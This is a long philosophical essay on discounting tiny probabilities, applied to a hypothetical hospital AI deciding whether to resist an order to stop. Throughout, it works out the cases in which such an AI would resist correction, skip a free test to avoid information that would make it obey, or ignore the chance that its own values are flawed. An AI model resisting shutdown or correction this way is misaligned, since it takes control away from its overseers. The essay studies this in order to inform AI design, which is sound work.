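- If the agent also refuses plans that it could get more cheaply, the trader can change the probabilities very slightly. The agent then pays a fixed fee for an almost worthless improvement.

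Kosonen doesn't think the argument depends on anyone exploiting the agent. An agent with these preferences would want to commit itself to the gamble before learning whether the choice will matter, and would rather not learn this even for free.

That is a serious problem for an AI under an order to stop. In case C, suppose the hospital AI can run a free test of its backups. The test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the five rivals can be true only if it fails. The hypotheses that favor overriding are just as likely whether it passes or fails. If the test fails, the rivals' combined probability rises to 5 in 1,000, and resisting is worth about −500,000 units, so the AI accepts the order. If it passes, the AI rules out all five rivals and resists.

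An expected utility maximizer would run the test, because it would lose nothing by doing so and would remove the risk of a 100,000,000-unit loss. But the AI with stochastic discounting ignores that risk before the test. To this AI, the test only brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to give up an option it values at 150 units. It therefore values resisting without the test about 0.15 units more than testing first, and would skip the test to avoid learning something that would make it obey.

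### Cibinel's dilemma

A second objection concerns the baseline. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored. Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure that distinguishes these lotteries from the mugger's offer. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either produces fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected utility theory or leads to cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

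Barrett illustrates the fanatical side with a choice between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research with a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. Tail discounting of final outcomes favors the charity. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, the chance of an outcome at least that good is above any plausible threshold. The donor then has to count the research's tiny contribution to that chance, and the rule favors the research.

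A hospital might well be in this position. Suppose there is already a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 100,000,000 units, whether or not the AI stops. If the AI discounts final outcomes, it can't ignore disasters of that size, so it counts all five rivals in case C and accepts correction. This is the right answer according to expected utility theory, but the AI would also have to count a single one-in-a-billion story that ended in a disaster of the same size.

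In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that most real decisions are like this. A candidate already has some chance of winning before anyone decides whether to vote, and humanity already has some chance of surviving before anyone donates to reduce the risk of extinction. Tarsney also thinks people should care about how things turn out, not how much difference they made. If that is right, the baseline version avoids fanaticism by measuring the difference people make when it should measure how things turn out.

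The baseline version leads to the cyclic side of the dilemma. Barrett gives an example with three prospects and a threshold that excludes a 5 percent chance:

- Cold pays $1,000,000 for certain.
- Medium has a 95 percent chance of paying $1,000,000 and adds a sure bonus of $50.
- Hot has a 90 percent chance of paying $1,000,000 and adds a sure bonus of $100.

Starting with Cold, the agent ignores the 5 percent chance of losing the million and pays a little to switch to Medium. Medium is now the baseline, and the agent pays to switch to Hot for the same reason. But compared with Hot, Cold offers an extra 10 percent chance of the million, which is too large to ignore. The agent pays to switch back to Cold, so it has paid three fees to end up where it began.

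Tarsney proves a more general result about agents that always prefer some fixed improvement in every possible outcome to a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a much better one. If every outcome can be improved, this preference conflicts with two very weak principles. One forbids cyclic preferences, and the other requires the agent to prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.

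The proof divides the possibilities into equally likely states, with enough of them that the probability of each is negligible. A version with only three states shows the pattern. Let each number be how many times the agent has received the improvement in that state:

(4, 4, 4) → (1, 5, 5) → (2, 2, 6) → (3, 3, 3)

At each step, the agent gains one improvement in every state but loses four in one of them. If it ignores what happens in any single state, it approves every step and ends up with three improvements for certain when it could have kept four.

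Tarsney notes that such cycles can be extremely long. An agent that ignores differences in probability below 1 in 10^15 may have no cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, which would make it hard to exploit. Barrett's cycle is much shorter because the agent in it starts counting the loss in full as soon as two small differences add up to more than the threshold.

An AI's designer can prevent cycles by permanently fixing the baseline at accepting correction, which a trader in a market may be unable to do. If Cold were the permanent baseline, Medium would be about $50 better and Hot about $100,000 worse, so the agent would choose Medium and stay there. It couldn't cycle, because each option would have a single value. However, its preference for Medium over Hot would then depend on a 5 percent difference in probability, which it would have ignored if it had started from Medium. This is a mild form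 of the sensitivity on the other side of Cibinel's dilemma, but it's probably better than cycling for an AI that has to compare stopping with several ways of continuing.

### Barrett's defense of moderation

Barrett accepts most of these objections but denies that they favor fanaticism. Barrett uses "moderate" for any view that rejects fanaticism. Barrett is most attracted to the baseline version of tail discounting.

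The argument begins with the devil's offer, in which each trade gives a slightly lower chance of a much longer life. Barrett thinks it works like the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities may be vague, so no single trade seems to cross it, though the whole series does. This would also explain why a threshold of exactly 1 in 144,768 sounds ridiculous.

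A vague threshold is less useful to a programmer, who has to put some number or range into the AI. In case C, the AI's answer changes between nine rivals and ten, and vagueness would only replace that sudden change with a range in which the answer is unclear.

Barrett also admits that baseline discounting can violate stochastic dominance. This principle requires an agent to prefer one prospect to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In Barrett's example, five states are equally likely, and the number of lives that will exist anyway is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. One option adds a life in every state. The other adds 1,000 lives in the first state and nothing elsewhere. The totals are

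(1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (1,000, 1, 2, 3, 4).

The second set of prospects has the same numbers as the first in a different order, except that 1,000 replaces 5, so it is clearly better. But an agent who ignores a 20 percent chance of making a difference chooses the first. Nobody would ignore a chance that large, but the example works with any probability if there are enough states. Barrett accepts this drawback because it comes from a principle many people find attractive, that a choice shouldn't depend on things it can't affect.

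Barrett replies that fanatics are vulnerable to a worse money pump. It uses two separate St. Petersburg games, one of which pays slightly more for every possible result. A fanatic who holds the ordinary game will pay a little to exchange it for the better one. Someone then plays the better game and reveals the prize, which is always finite. A fanatic values an unplayed St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so the fanatic will pay any finite amount to get the original game back. An agent who discounts small probabilities gives the game a modest value and doesn't do this.

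Kosonen also notes that agents with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to money pumps. Capping utilities would avoid them, but Barrett rejects caps because, if the world is already close enough to the cap, an agent could prefer a 1 in 10^18 chance of adding one life to a nearly empty world over a near certainty of adding 10^60 lives to a populous one.

This is a good defense against the claim that discounting is uniquely irrational, but it is less helpful in the case of the hospital AI, whose list contains no infinite games. All the numbers in case C are finite, and expected utility theory handles them without paradox. The AI goes wrong there only because it has a threshold. Barrett's comparison shows that a designer who wants to stop the AI from chasing enormous, improbable gains must accept some defect. But the designer could reasonably prefer a defect that never makes the AI resist when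 resisting has a negative expected value.

Tarsney suggests a position between fanaticism and its opposite, in which a rational agent may have no preference in some of these cases. The agent can pass up long shots most of the time but must respect the preferences that its earlier choices imply, which prevents it from completing a cycle. A designer could adapt this idea by letting the hospital AI prefer resisting only if expected utility and stochastic discounting both favor it, and instructing it to accept correction otherwise. The AI would then accept correction in cases B, C and D, and would ignore a lone mugger. It would still resist on the original list of 200 hypotheses with no rivals, because both methods give +150.

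## Replacing improbability with abnormality

Given the original list of 200 hypotheses with no rivals, the hospital AI resists correction under every rule that discounts the hypotheses together. It accepts correction if they are discounted separately, but only until someone merges them into a single hypothesis. Smith proposes keeping a threshold but applying it to abnormality instead of improbability.

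An agent with a probability threshold uses probability both to determine which outcomes it may ignore and to weight the rest. On Smith's view, the agent still weights outcomes by probability, but normic risk determines which ones it may ignore. The more special explanation an outcome would need, the lower its normic risk. If a bus ride normally takes 20 minutes, a longer one needs a special explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A poker player whose three of a kind loses to a better hand is unlucky, but the loss needs no special explanation.

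Smith gives each proposition a degree of abnormality, ab, relative to the agent's evidence. The most normal propositions have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on. The degrees follow three rules:

- A proposition that is true in every possible case has degree 0.
- A contradiction has an infinite degree.
- ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}

The threshold is now a degree of abnormality, and the agent may ignore any outcome above it. The rest of the calculation is the same as in naive discounting.

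### Why pooling makes no difference

The third rule reflects how a disjunction can be explained. "An intruder stole the password or someone blackmailed the engineer" is true if and only if at least one of its parts is true, so explaining either part is enough. The disjunction is therefore exactly as abnormal as its less abnormal part.

Suppose the AI's threshold is degree 2 and each of the 200 hypotheses has degree 3. The statement that at least one of them is true also has degree 3, however many hypotheses of that degree are on the list, so the AI may ignore it. Resisting is then worth −50 units, and the AI accepts correction.

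The AI can't end up discarding every outcome either. If it divides the ordinary case by which patient calls the pharmacy, every version has degree 0 and stays in the calculation, because no patient's call needs a special explanation.

How the AI lists its hypotheses can still matter if they differ in abnormality. Suppose 199 of them have degree 3 and the last has degree 0 because it only requires that a random fault garbled the order. If the AI merges all 200, the merged outcome has degree 0, so the AI counts the full 1 in 5,000 probability and resists, since resisting is then worth +150 units. If it lists them separately, it counts only the garbled order, which contributes one unit, and resisting is worth about −49 units. Smith proves that once no outcome combines possibilities with different degrees, dividing the outcomes further changes nothing. An AI using this rule should therefore divide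 its list at least that finely.

### The lottery paradox

Probability thresholds cause the same trouble in the theory of belief, as the lottery paradox shows. Henry Kyburg published it in 1961. Suppose someone believes any statement with a probability of at least 0.99999. In a fair lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99999 chance of losing, so this person believes of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

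*Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) discusses a fix by Keith Lehrer, who would accept a statement only if it is also more probable than every competing statement. In a fair lottery all the tickets tie, so a person forms no belief about any of them. But the article then considers a biased lottery, where no tickets tie because each has a slightly different chance of winning. Kosonen's rule for merging outcomes failed in much the same way, because of small differences in value.

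Many philosophers conclude that a person can be justified in believing each of several things without being justified in believing them all together. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith instead denies that a person is justified in believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose. On a normic theory, the odds alone can't justify that belief, because a win wouldn't need a special explanation.

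Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* raises a puzzle for the normic theory. Suppose someone is about to flip 100 fair coins. The chance that they will all land heads is less than 1 in 10^30. But if all heads needs no more explanation than any other sequence, the normic theory seems to imply that no one is justified in believing that the coins won't all land heads. Smith says that the puzzle has no obvious solution.

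The same reasoning applies to the St. Petersburg game. A long run of tails is as normal as any other sequence of tosses, so a normic threshold does not let an agent ignore the enormous prizes, and the game's expected value is still infinite. The threshold protects an agent from a mugger with an absurd story, but not from a genuine lottery with a large enough prize.

### The death lottery

Smith thinks some improbable outcomes should count however improbable they are. Suppose someone puts one marked ticket in a barrel with many blank ones and draws at random. If the marked ticket comes up, an innocent person dies. With enough tickets, the chance of this death is below any probability threshold and below the chance of killing someone on a short drive.

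Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, but would not run the death lottery to get them. An agent with a probability threshold can't make this distinction, because it ignores the small chance of death in both cases. If the lottery's painkillers were slightly cheaper, the agent would have to choose the lottery.

Normic risk distinguishes the two cases. A death on the drive would mean that the brakes had failed or someone had run into the road, but the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other. Some ticket has to come up, so the disjunction of all the possible draws has degree 0. The disjunction rule then implies that if all the draws are equally normal, each has degree 0 too, so no ticket is ever negligible.

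The normic test only guarantees that the agent includes the death in its calculation. The agent still multiplies the badness of the death by its probability, so unless that badness is infinite, a large enough lottery would make the product very small.

### Twenty supports

The disjunction rule also has an awkward consequence. Smith describes a building after an earthquake, where 20 supports hold up the roof and it will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so a failure would be both improbable and abnormal.

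Probabilities add up across the supports. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the roof would have a 64 percent chance of collapsing. But the collapse is just as abnormal as the failure of a single support, so someone deciding whether to live in the building could ignore it.

Under a stricter threshold, the person would have to count the collapse, but Smith admits that choosing one just for this case looks ad hoc. He also points out that a probability threshold does no better, because anyone can divide the collapse into outcomes too improbable to count. For the same reason, he rejects a mixed test under which the person ignores an outcome only if it is both improbable and abnormal, and he leaves the problem open.

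Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) think in *A unified theory of risk* that the normic theory gets the structure of risk wrong, because risks add up. Someone who loses a bet if a die lands on five or six is at greater risk than someone who loses only on a six, but the normic theory counts the two risks as equal.

Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, responds by extending the scale. A proposition's normic risk becomes the amount of explanation its falsity would need, minus the amount its truth would need. For someone who has just woken up with the curtains drawn, neither rain nor dry weather needs explaining, so the risk of rain is 0. If they then hear drops on the window and find a wet umbrella by the door, dry weather would need explaining, so the risk of rain becomes positive.

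Positive risks can add up. If a driver sets off with a nearly empty tank and a leaking tire and nothing goes wrong, there are two strokes of luck to explain. But negative risks still follow the disjunction rule, which Smith defends as the reasoning behind a safety checklist. A driver who has checked the fuel, the oil and the tires concludes that the risk of anything going wrong is low. The risks of the supports failing are also negative, so the new scale doesn't help with the roof.

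Hirvelä and Paterson's own measure adds up all the possible worlds where something happens, giving more weight to worlds similar to the actual one. On this measure, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 can add up to 0.3. They regard ignoring small risks as a practical shortcut, as when a law firm doesn't have time to consider every risk of taking on a client. Lack of time would hardly justify the hospital AI in ignoring its list, since an AI that can write 200 stories can also add up their probabilities. Smith replies that if risks can be added, they must also be divisible. Each ticket in a fair lottery with n tickets then has a risk of 1/n, and the risk in the death lottery becomes negligible again.

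The preface paradox is a counterpart of the roof case in the theory of belief. An author has good evidence for every sentence in a book but also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, argue that normic theories give the wrong result in this case. Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, uses a normic theory to answer a newer paradox that combines the preface and lottery paradoxes.

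Limiting the total probability of everything the agent ignores may repair the mixed test. Smith's argument against the test assumes that the agent checks the probability of each outcome separately, but a limit on the total would not depend on how the agent divided the outcomes. Pruss considered such a limit, but it left open which possibilities to ignore. The agent could settle that by ignoring the most abnormal ones first. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the hospital AI could ignore its 200 stories, which have a total probability of 1 in 5,000, but nobody could ignore the roof. However, this is pooling again with a higher threshold, and a long enough list of far-fetched stories would still exceed it.

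### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three other objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* One concerns dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option that is worse in some state of the world and better in none. Suppose two playground paints cost the same and differ only in that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. A buyer who ignores the condition will rank the two paints equally.

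Smith is tempted to accept this result, but *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* also offers a tiebreaker. If two options are equally good once the agent leaves out the negligible states, the agent picks the one with the higher ordinary expected utility. This tiebreaker wouldn't fix naive discounting's problem with dominance, because naive discounting can ignore different possibilities for different options. It works for Smith's newer version, which ignores the same states for every option. The tiebreaker doesn't apply to the hospital AI, because resisting is 50 units worse in the ordinary case.

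Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the test lets people skip easy precautions. Diabetes, Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are all abnormal but have effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, the absence of a disease may need as much explanation as its presence.

Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that some conditions, such as Lyme disease, have no early symptoms. Smith replies by imagining that he wonders whether he has Lyme disease while booking a trip abroad. He thinks he may ignore the possibility if he has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite. If he found a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and he might have to consider it. This reply is less convincing for a condition that is abnormal but common. The normic test might let someone ignore a high probability of death, because on Smith's view statistics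 alone don't determine what needs explaining.

The objection about easy precautions matters for the hospital AI because it can usually send the engineer a message. Suppose sending a warning loses one unit of value and would prevent the harm on just 20 of the 200 hypotheses. The warning's ordinary expected value is 20 − 1 = 19 units, but an AI that ignored all 200 hypotheses would count only the lost unit. A designer could avoid this by having the AI use the normic test to decide whether to resist, and ordinary expected utility to decide whether to warn.

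The remaining objection is that the worst outcomes may also be the most abnormal. For example, extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are both more dangerous and more unusual. Smith answers that a high reading doesn't need a special explanation just because we know the average level, though it would need one if tests had already cleared the building materials.

Smith accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks this is correct. Suppose the road to one of two grocery stores passes some embassies. Driving that way slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could wreck urgent negotiations and cause a nuclear war. He doesn't think this risk should determine which store someone chooses.

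### Kaczmarek's test

Kaczmarek independently developed a similar idea, using two offers with the same expected value. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for someone's pocket change and promises to cast a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. She will release it in return for the pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would ignore the mugger but accept the warlord's offer, because snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the world, while a successful spell would overturn it.

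An early version of the test measures how far each possibility is from the agent's model of the world, and lets the agent ignore anything too distant. This goes wrong when the agent is unsure which model is right. In Kaczmarek's example, two models have a probability of 49 percent each and a third has 2 percent. Under each model, a different event is at distance 1 and the others are at 100 or 200. The event closest under the third model has an average distance of about 98, while the other two average 102.49 each. With a cutoff of 100, the agent would treat the third model's event as certain.

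Under the final version, an agent may ignore an outcome only if it occurs solely in models that the agent considers very improbable, both individually and together. A roof collapse and a death lottery both fit ordinary models, so the agent may not ignore them. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith would allow people to ignore the snow.

The final test pools the probabilities of models instead of outcomes. If all 200 of the hospital AI's hypotheses require the same strange model, which has a probability of 5 in a million, the AI can ignore the whole list however finely it divides the stories. But if each hypothesis needs its own strange model, with a probability of one in a million, the models' combined probability is 1 in 5,000. The AI could then ignore each hypothesis but perhaps not their disjunction, depending on how small a share counts as tiny, which Kaczmarek doesn't specify.

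### Secret takeovers and random errors

Smith and Kaczmarek wrote about people, but both tests can also apply to an AI that has been ordered to stop. The AI might consider the hypothesis that somebody has secretly taken over its overseers. An intruder would have had to seize their accounts, keep the logs looking normal and fool their colleagues. This would take a lot of special explanation, so the AI may ignore the hypothesis under Smith's test.

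Kaczmarek's test probably also lets an AI ignore the possibility of a takeover if the takeover is extensive. He thinks a person may ignore the possibility of being a brain in a vat, even if it breaks no law of nature, because the person would then be wrong about so many important things. An AI whose overseers had been impostors for months would also be wrong about a lot. But a single stolen password fits an ordinary model of the world, so under this test the AI would have to take that possibility into account.

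A random error is different. Suppose one in a million of the overseers' instructions arrives garbled, for no particular reason. Over many instructions some will be garbled, and this one is as likely to be garbled as any other, so the AI has to count the possibility under both tests. That doesn't mean the AI should resist, because one such possibility adds only one unit to the value of resisting.

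Two hundred such errors would be enough to make the AI resist, though. If each hypothesis is that stopping will corrupt a different drug's doses at random, all of them have degree 0, so the AI counts them and resists, at +150 units. If the hypotheses are about stolen passwords, blackmail and solar storms, and each needs a special explanation, Smith's normic test lets the AI ignore them all and accept correction. The test therefore separates unrelated far-fetched stories from versions of one fault, whereas a probability threshold treats them the same.

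A designer can therefore expect an AI with a normic threshold to dismiss far-fetched reasons to resist, but not mundane ones. Testing can reduce their number. If developers have shown that the transfer software protects half-written records, a corrupted dose would mean that this protection had failed, and the AI might be able to ignore that possibility.

Abnormality is also harder to check than probability. An overseer can compare an estimated probability with records of how often something happens, but no such record shows how much explanation a hypothesis needs. The AI would have to judge this itself, and someone could influence its judgment by planting evidence. Like the tick bite, a suspicious login planted in the hospital's logs would make a takeover seem to need less explanation.

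### Rival hypotheses under the same tests

Some rival stories are as far-fetched as the ones they counter. A story in which an intruder started the transfer to steal the records needs about as much explanation as one in which an intruder sent the order to stop, so the AI can ignore both.

More ordinary rival hypotheses are harder to ignore. The order to stop is like the wet umbrella, because it would need explaining if nothing were wrong with the transfer or the AI. So the hypothesis that the AI has misunderstood its task, or that training has left a flaw in its values, may need little further explanation. The normic test therefore favors correction more than a probability threshold does, at least when the reasons to resist are elaborate and the reasons to stop are routine.

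The two sides can also differ in the opposite way. In case C, five rivals with enormous losses oppose 200 override-favoring hypotheses with smaller gains, and case D is the reverse. The value of resisting, in units, depends on which side passes the normic test:

| What the AI counts | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | −50 (accept) | −50 (accept) |
| Only the override-favoring hypotheses | +150 (resist) | +450 (resist) |
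| Only the rivals | −550 (accept) | −250 (accept) |
| Both sides | −350 (accept) | +250 (resist) |

Pooling by direction failed in case C because the five rivals' combined probability was too low. The normic test doesn't depend on that probability, but it can produce the same +150 if corrupted doses are routine and wiping every hospital's records would need a special explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson's point about radon suggests that this could happen often, since the worst disasters usually require more things to go wrong.

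The rule also has to require the AI to ignore abnormal hypotheses, not just permit it to. Kaczmarek notices that a permissive rule would let someone choose the worse of two outlandish bets by ignoring the better one and counting the other. Under such a rule, an AI could count every far-fetched reason to resist and ignore every far-fetched rival.

The problem of the 20 supports is most serious for the rival hypothesis that the AI's values are wrong. Developers might test for hundreds of possible flaws and find none. If the AI had any particular flaw despite the test results, that would need a special explanation, such as a faulty test. So would its having at least one of the flaws. The AI could therefore ignore the possibility that its values are wrong, which is a main reason to defer to the engineer, even if the tests were so imperfect that it probably had some flaw.

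## Pooling across many decisions and many copies

The hospital example has so far involved a single order to stop. But a company that sells an AI model usually runs many copies of it, which together may receive billions of such orders. Something with a negligible chance of happening on any one order can then be almost certain to happen at least once. Anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore has to choose which decisions to pool, as well as which hypotheses.

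### Local and global thresholds

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that neither way of making this choice is acceptable. They oppose any rule that lets people ignore a risk because it is small enough (a de minimis risk).

No single threshold for ignoring small risks suits every context. If 100 people each run a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000, probably none of them will die of it, and ignoring the risk might be reasonable. In a world of 10^20 people, a risk of 1 in a trillion per person would kill about 100 million. So the threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk, and someone has to decide which group to count.

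Suppose a new chemical gives each of 5 million workplaces a 1 in a million chance of a death, and risks below 1 in 100,000 count as negligible. Each workplace can ignore the risk, but across all of them the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a practically certain death is not negligible, which means the regulator should consider the risk to the whole population.

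That would require the regulator to add up the chemical's risks far into the future and allow for other chemicals that companies will introduce later, which nobody knows enough to do. Even a perfectly rational regulator might be unable to do it, because the future may not be settled yet. And if regulators could pick any level they liked, whether a given risk was negligible would depend on their choice.

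The dilemma also weakens a practical argument for thresholds, that ignoring small risks saves effort. Checking that a risk is small enough across a whole population over time takes more work than estimating it for one workplace.

The global approach may be less hopeless than this suggests. To show that a risk is too large to ignore, the regulator only needs to add up known exposures until the total passes the threshold, but she can't show that the total will stay below it. Similarly, a company running an AI model can count the orders its copies have received, but it doesn't know how long customers will use the model or whether later models will behave the same way.

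### Repeated risks

The same difficulty arises for one person making choices over time. Isaacs objected in 2016 that discounting lets an agent take an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

Suppose an agent ignores risks below a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and can earn a cent by taking a 1 in 200,000 risk of death. The agent takes the cent. If the same offer comes a million times, the agent accepts every time, for at most $10,000 in total, and has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving to collect it all. An expected utility maximizer would refuse the first offer unless they valued their life at less than $2,000.

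According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and shouldn't discount a risk in any of them if its total probability across all of them is above the threshold. The agent with the cents would then refuse from the start. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the forum post that proposed merging outcomes of similar value, treats seat belts in much the same way, with people deciding whether to wear one as a general commitment, judged over a lifetime and not trip by trip.

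This reply assumes that rational agents can commit themselves to future choices. Suppose an agent has refused 999,999 of the offers and is considering the last. The risk is now 1 in 200,000, the same as in a single offer that the agent would accept. Kosonen suggests that a resolute agent could stick to the original plan, although combining resolute choice with discounting gave terrible results in the money pump. An AI's designer could at least build in this commitment, which people find hard to make for themselves.

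Pooling a risk over one person's lifetime may also cover too little time or too few people. If 8 billion people each accept a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of death for some trivial convenience, about 40,000 of them will die from it, even though each person pooled the risk over a whole life.

### Which choices are similar

The proposal to judge similar choices together needs a criterion for which choices count as similar. Kosonen asks whether the choices must concern the same thing, such as stopping a particular asteroid, or only involve similarly small probabilities. She also asks what should happen if different agents assign different probabilities to the same event.

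Which orders an AI pools can determine whether a possibility counts. Suppose that resisting correction is warranted in 1 of every billion orders to stop. With the hospital AI's threshold of 1 in 100,000, the possibility counts once the AI pools about 10,000 orders. A copy that receives 500 orders a year would ignore the possibility if it pooled only those orders, but not if it pooled the orders given to every copy.

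Dividing the orders by type can bring the probability back down. Ten billion orders could be sorted by industry, task and time of day into 2 million types of 5,000 each, and the probability for each type would fall below the threshold. This is the same disjunction problem, applied to decisions instead of hypotheses.

A designer could avoid some of this by pooling all the decisions that one rule governs. If a single round of training determines how the model responds to orders in hospitals and in banks, the designer has made one choice about both, even if they call it two rules. The boundary between one choice and the next is less clear when a company retrains the model every few months and most of its behavior carries over.

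Adding copies doesn't always raise the chance that at least one has a good reason to resist. As with stories that share a premise, if every copy's reason depends on the same supplier having been compromised, a million copies are no more likely than one to include a copy with a good reason.

### Small chances in large groups

Kosonen quotes Derek Parfit's advice on small chances from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit allows that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if they may affect a very large number of people or if the chance will be taken a very large number of times. In those cases, they should include the chance in the expected benefit at its actual size.

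Voting is the standard example. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is then $500, which seems worth the trip to the polling station.

A discounter can't give this justification, because treating the chance of deciding the election as zero makes the expected benefit zero. Some philosophers have accepted that result. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) cites Miller and Sartorius, who argued that leaving such contributions to others is often both rational and moral because one person's share is unlikely to matter. Buchanan used similar reasoning against the Marxist prediction that workers will revolt because revolution is in their common interest. A worker might gain a lot from a successful revolution, but the chance that one more participant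 makes it succeed is negligible.

The results are worse when a disaster depends on the contributions. In a case that Kosonen calls Asteroid, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many operators each have a defense system with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and using it has a small downside. If enough of them try, one will almost certainly succeed. But an operator who discounts small probabilities ignores the chance that their own attempt will make a difference, and so sees only the downside of trying. If all the operators do this, nobody tries, and the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth.

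Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards. In another of Kosonen's examples, a man fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, so the shot appears better for every individual, even though it will probably injure someone.

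Kosonen says that to avoid these dilemmas, discounters must consider whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could each adopt a threshold low enough that the dilemmas don't arise. Or they could extend Smith and Monton's reply from one person's choices to everyone's, so that nobody discounts if the total probability is above the threshold.

A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post about her argument, asks why a single person should care about this collective probability, since that person can't choose what other people do. Kosonen gives several possible reasons. For instance, rule consequentialists choose rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, and an operator's decision to launch may be evidence that similar operators will launch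 too. The reader isn't convinced by the first reason, because a person can't choose the procedures that everyone else follows. The reader finds evidential decision theory plausible but doubts that it makes enough difference unless people also count similar agents across a vast multiverse, which the reader thinks probably exists.

These doubts are reasonable for a voter or an asteroid operator, but they are much weaker for copies of an AI model. The designer chooses the procedure that all the copies follow, and because the copies will usually respond alike to the same situation, one copy's decision is strong evidence about what the others will decide.

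Counting the whole group also has drawbacks, because it makes what an agent should do depend on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and have no effect on the agent's surroundings. An operator should launch if theirs is one of a million defense systems, but not if it is the only one on Earth. Whether the hospital AI should count a danger to its patients could depend on how many other hospitals had bought the model.

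Deciding who belongs to the group is also hard. Kosonen varies the asteroid case so that there are many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defense system. If the operators consider only their own planets, they all do nothing and every planet is lost, although at least one would probably have survived if they had all tried. But if they count everybody everywhere, they might hardly ever discount anything. An agent might even assign a tiny probability to countless others being in the same position. Discounting then looks right if the agent discounts that possibility, because the group is small, and wrong if it doesn't, because the group is enormous.

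Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, examines a similar argument about theories that allow people to be cautious about risk. It holds that these theories agree with risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases, because each decision belongs to a very long sequence and the average result comes close to the expected one. Likewise, if a discounter pools enough independent decisions, the threshold will probably no longer exclude anything important.

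### One rule for resisting

Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* is unusual in applying a threshold directly to AI. It proposes that AI agents disregard extreme outcomes below a cutoff probability, so that nobody can exploit them with offers like the mugger's. To see how the number of decisions affects such a cutoff, suppose a designer is considering a rule that makes an AI resist correction whenever it judges the situation to be exceptional, and that copies of the AI will receive 10 billion orders to stop.

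- Resisting is warranted in 1 of every billion orders, or 10 in total, and the AI recognizes all of them.
- The AI wrongly judges the situation to be exceptional in 1 of every million orders, or 10,000 in total.
- Each warranted case of resisting gains 1,000,000 units, and each mistake costs 50.

The rule then gains 10,000,000 units and loses 500,000, for a net gain of 9,500,000. If each mistake costs 5,000 units instead, the loss is 50,000,000 and the rule is 40,000,000 units worse than always accepting correction. It breaks even when a mistake costs 1,000 units. In general, the rule pays if

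w × G > m × C,

where w is the rate of warranted cases, m is the rate of mistakes, G is the gain and C is the average cost of a mistake.

The number of decisions doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies both sides equally. But it matters a great deal when there is a discounting threshold. The table shows what the rule appears to be worth, in units, to a designer who uses the hospital AI's threshold of 1 in 100,000 and pools the warranted cases and the mistakes separately.

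| Decisions pooled | What the designer counts | Value if a mistake costs 50 | Value if a mistake costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Only mistakes | −0.05 | −5 |
| 1 million | Both | +950 | −4,000 |
| 10 billion | Both | +9,500,000 | −40,000,000 |

The case for the rule depends on how many decisions the designer considers together, even though each individual order stays the same. For a single decision, the designer has no reason to adopt or reject the rule. From about 10 decisions upward, the mistakes count, and the rule looks bad whether each mistake does a little harm or a lot. The warranted cases count only from about 10,000 decisions, when the rule starts to look good if mistakes do little harm.

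So a designer can't decide whether to let an AI resist just by pooling across decisions. Pooling makes both warranted cases and mistakes too probable to ignore. The chance of at least one warranted case is about 99.995 percent if the cases are independent. The decision then depends on the error rates and how much harm the errors would do.

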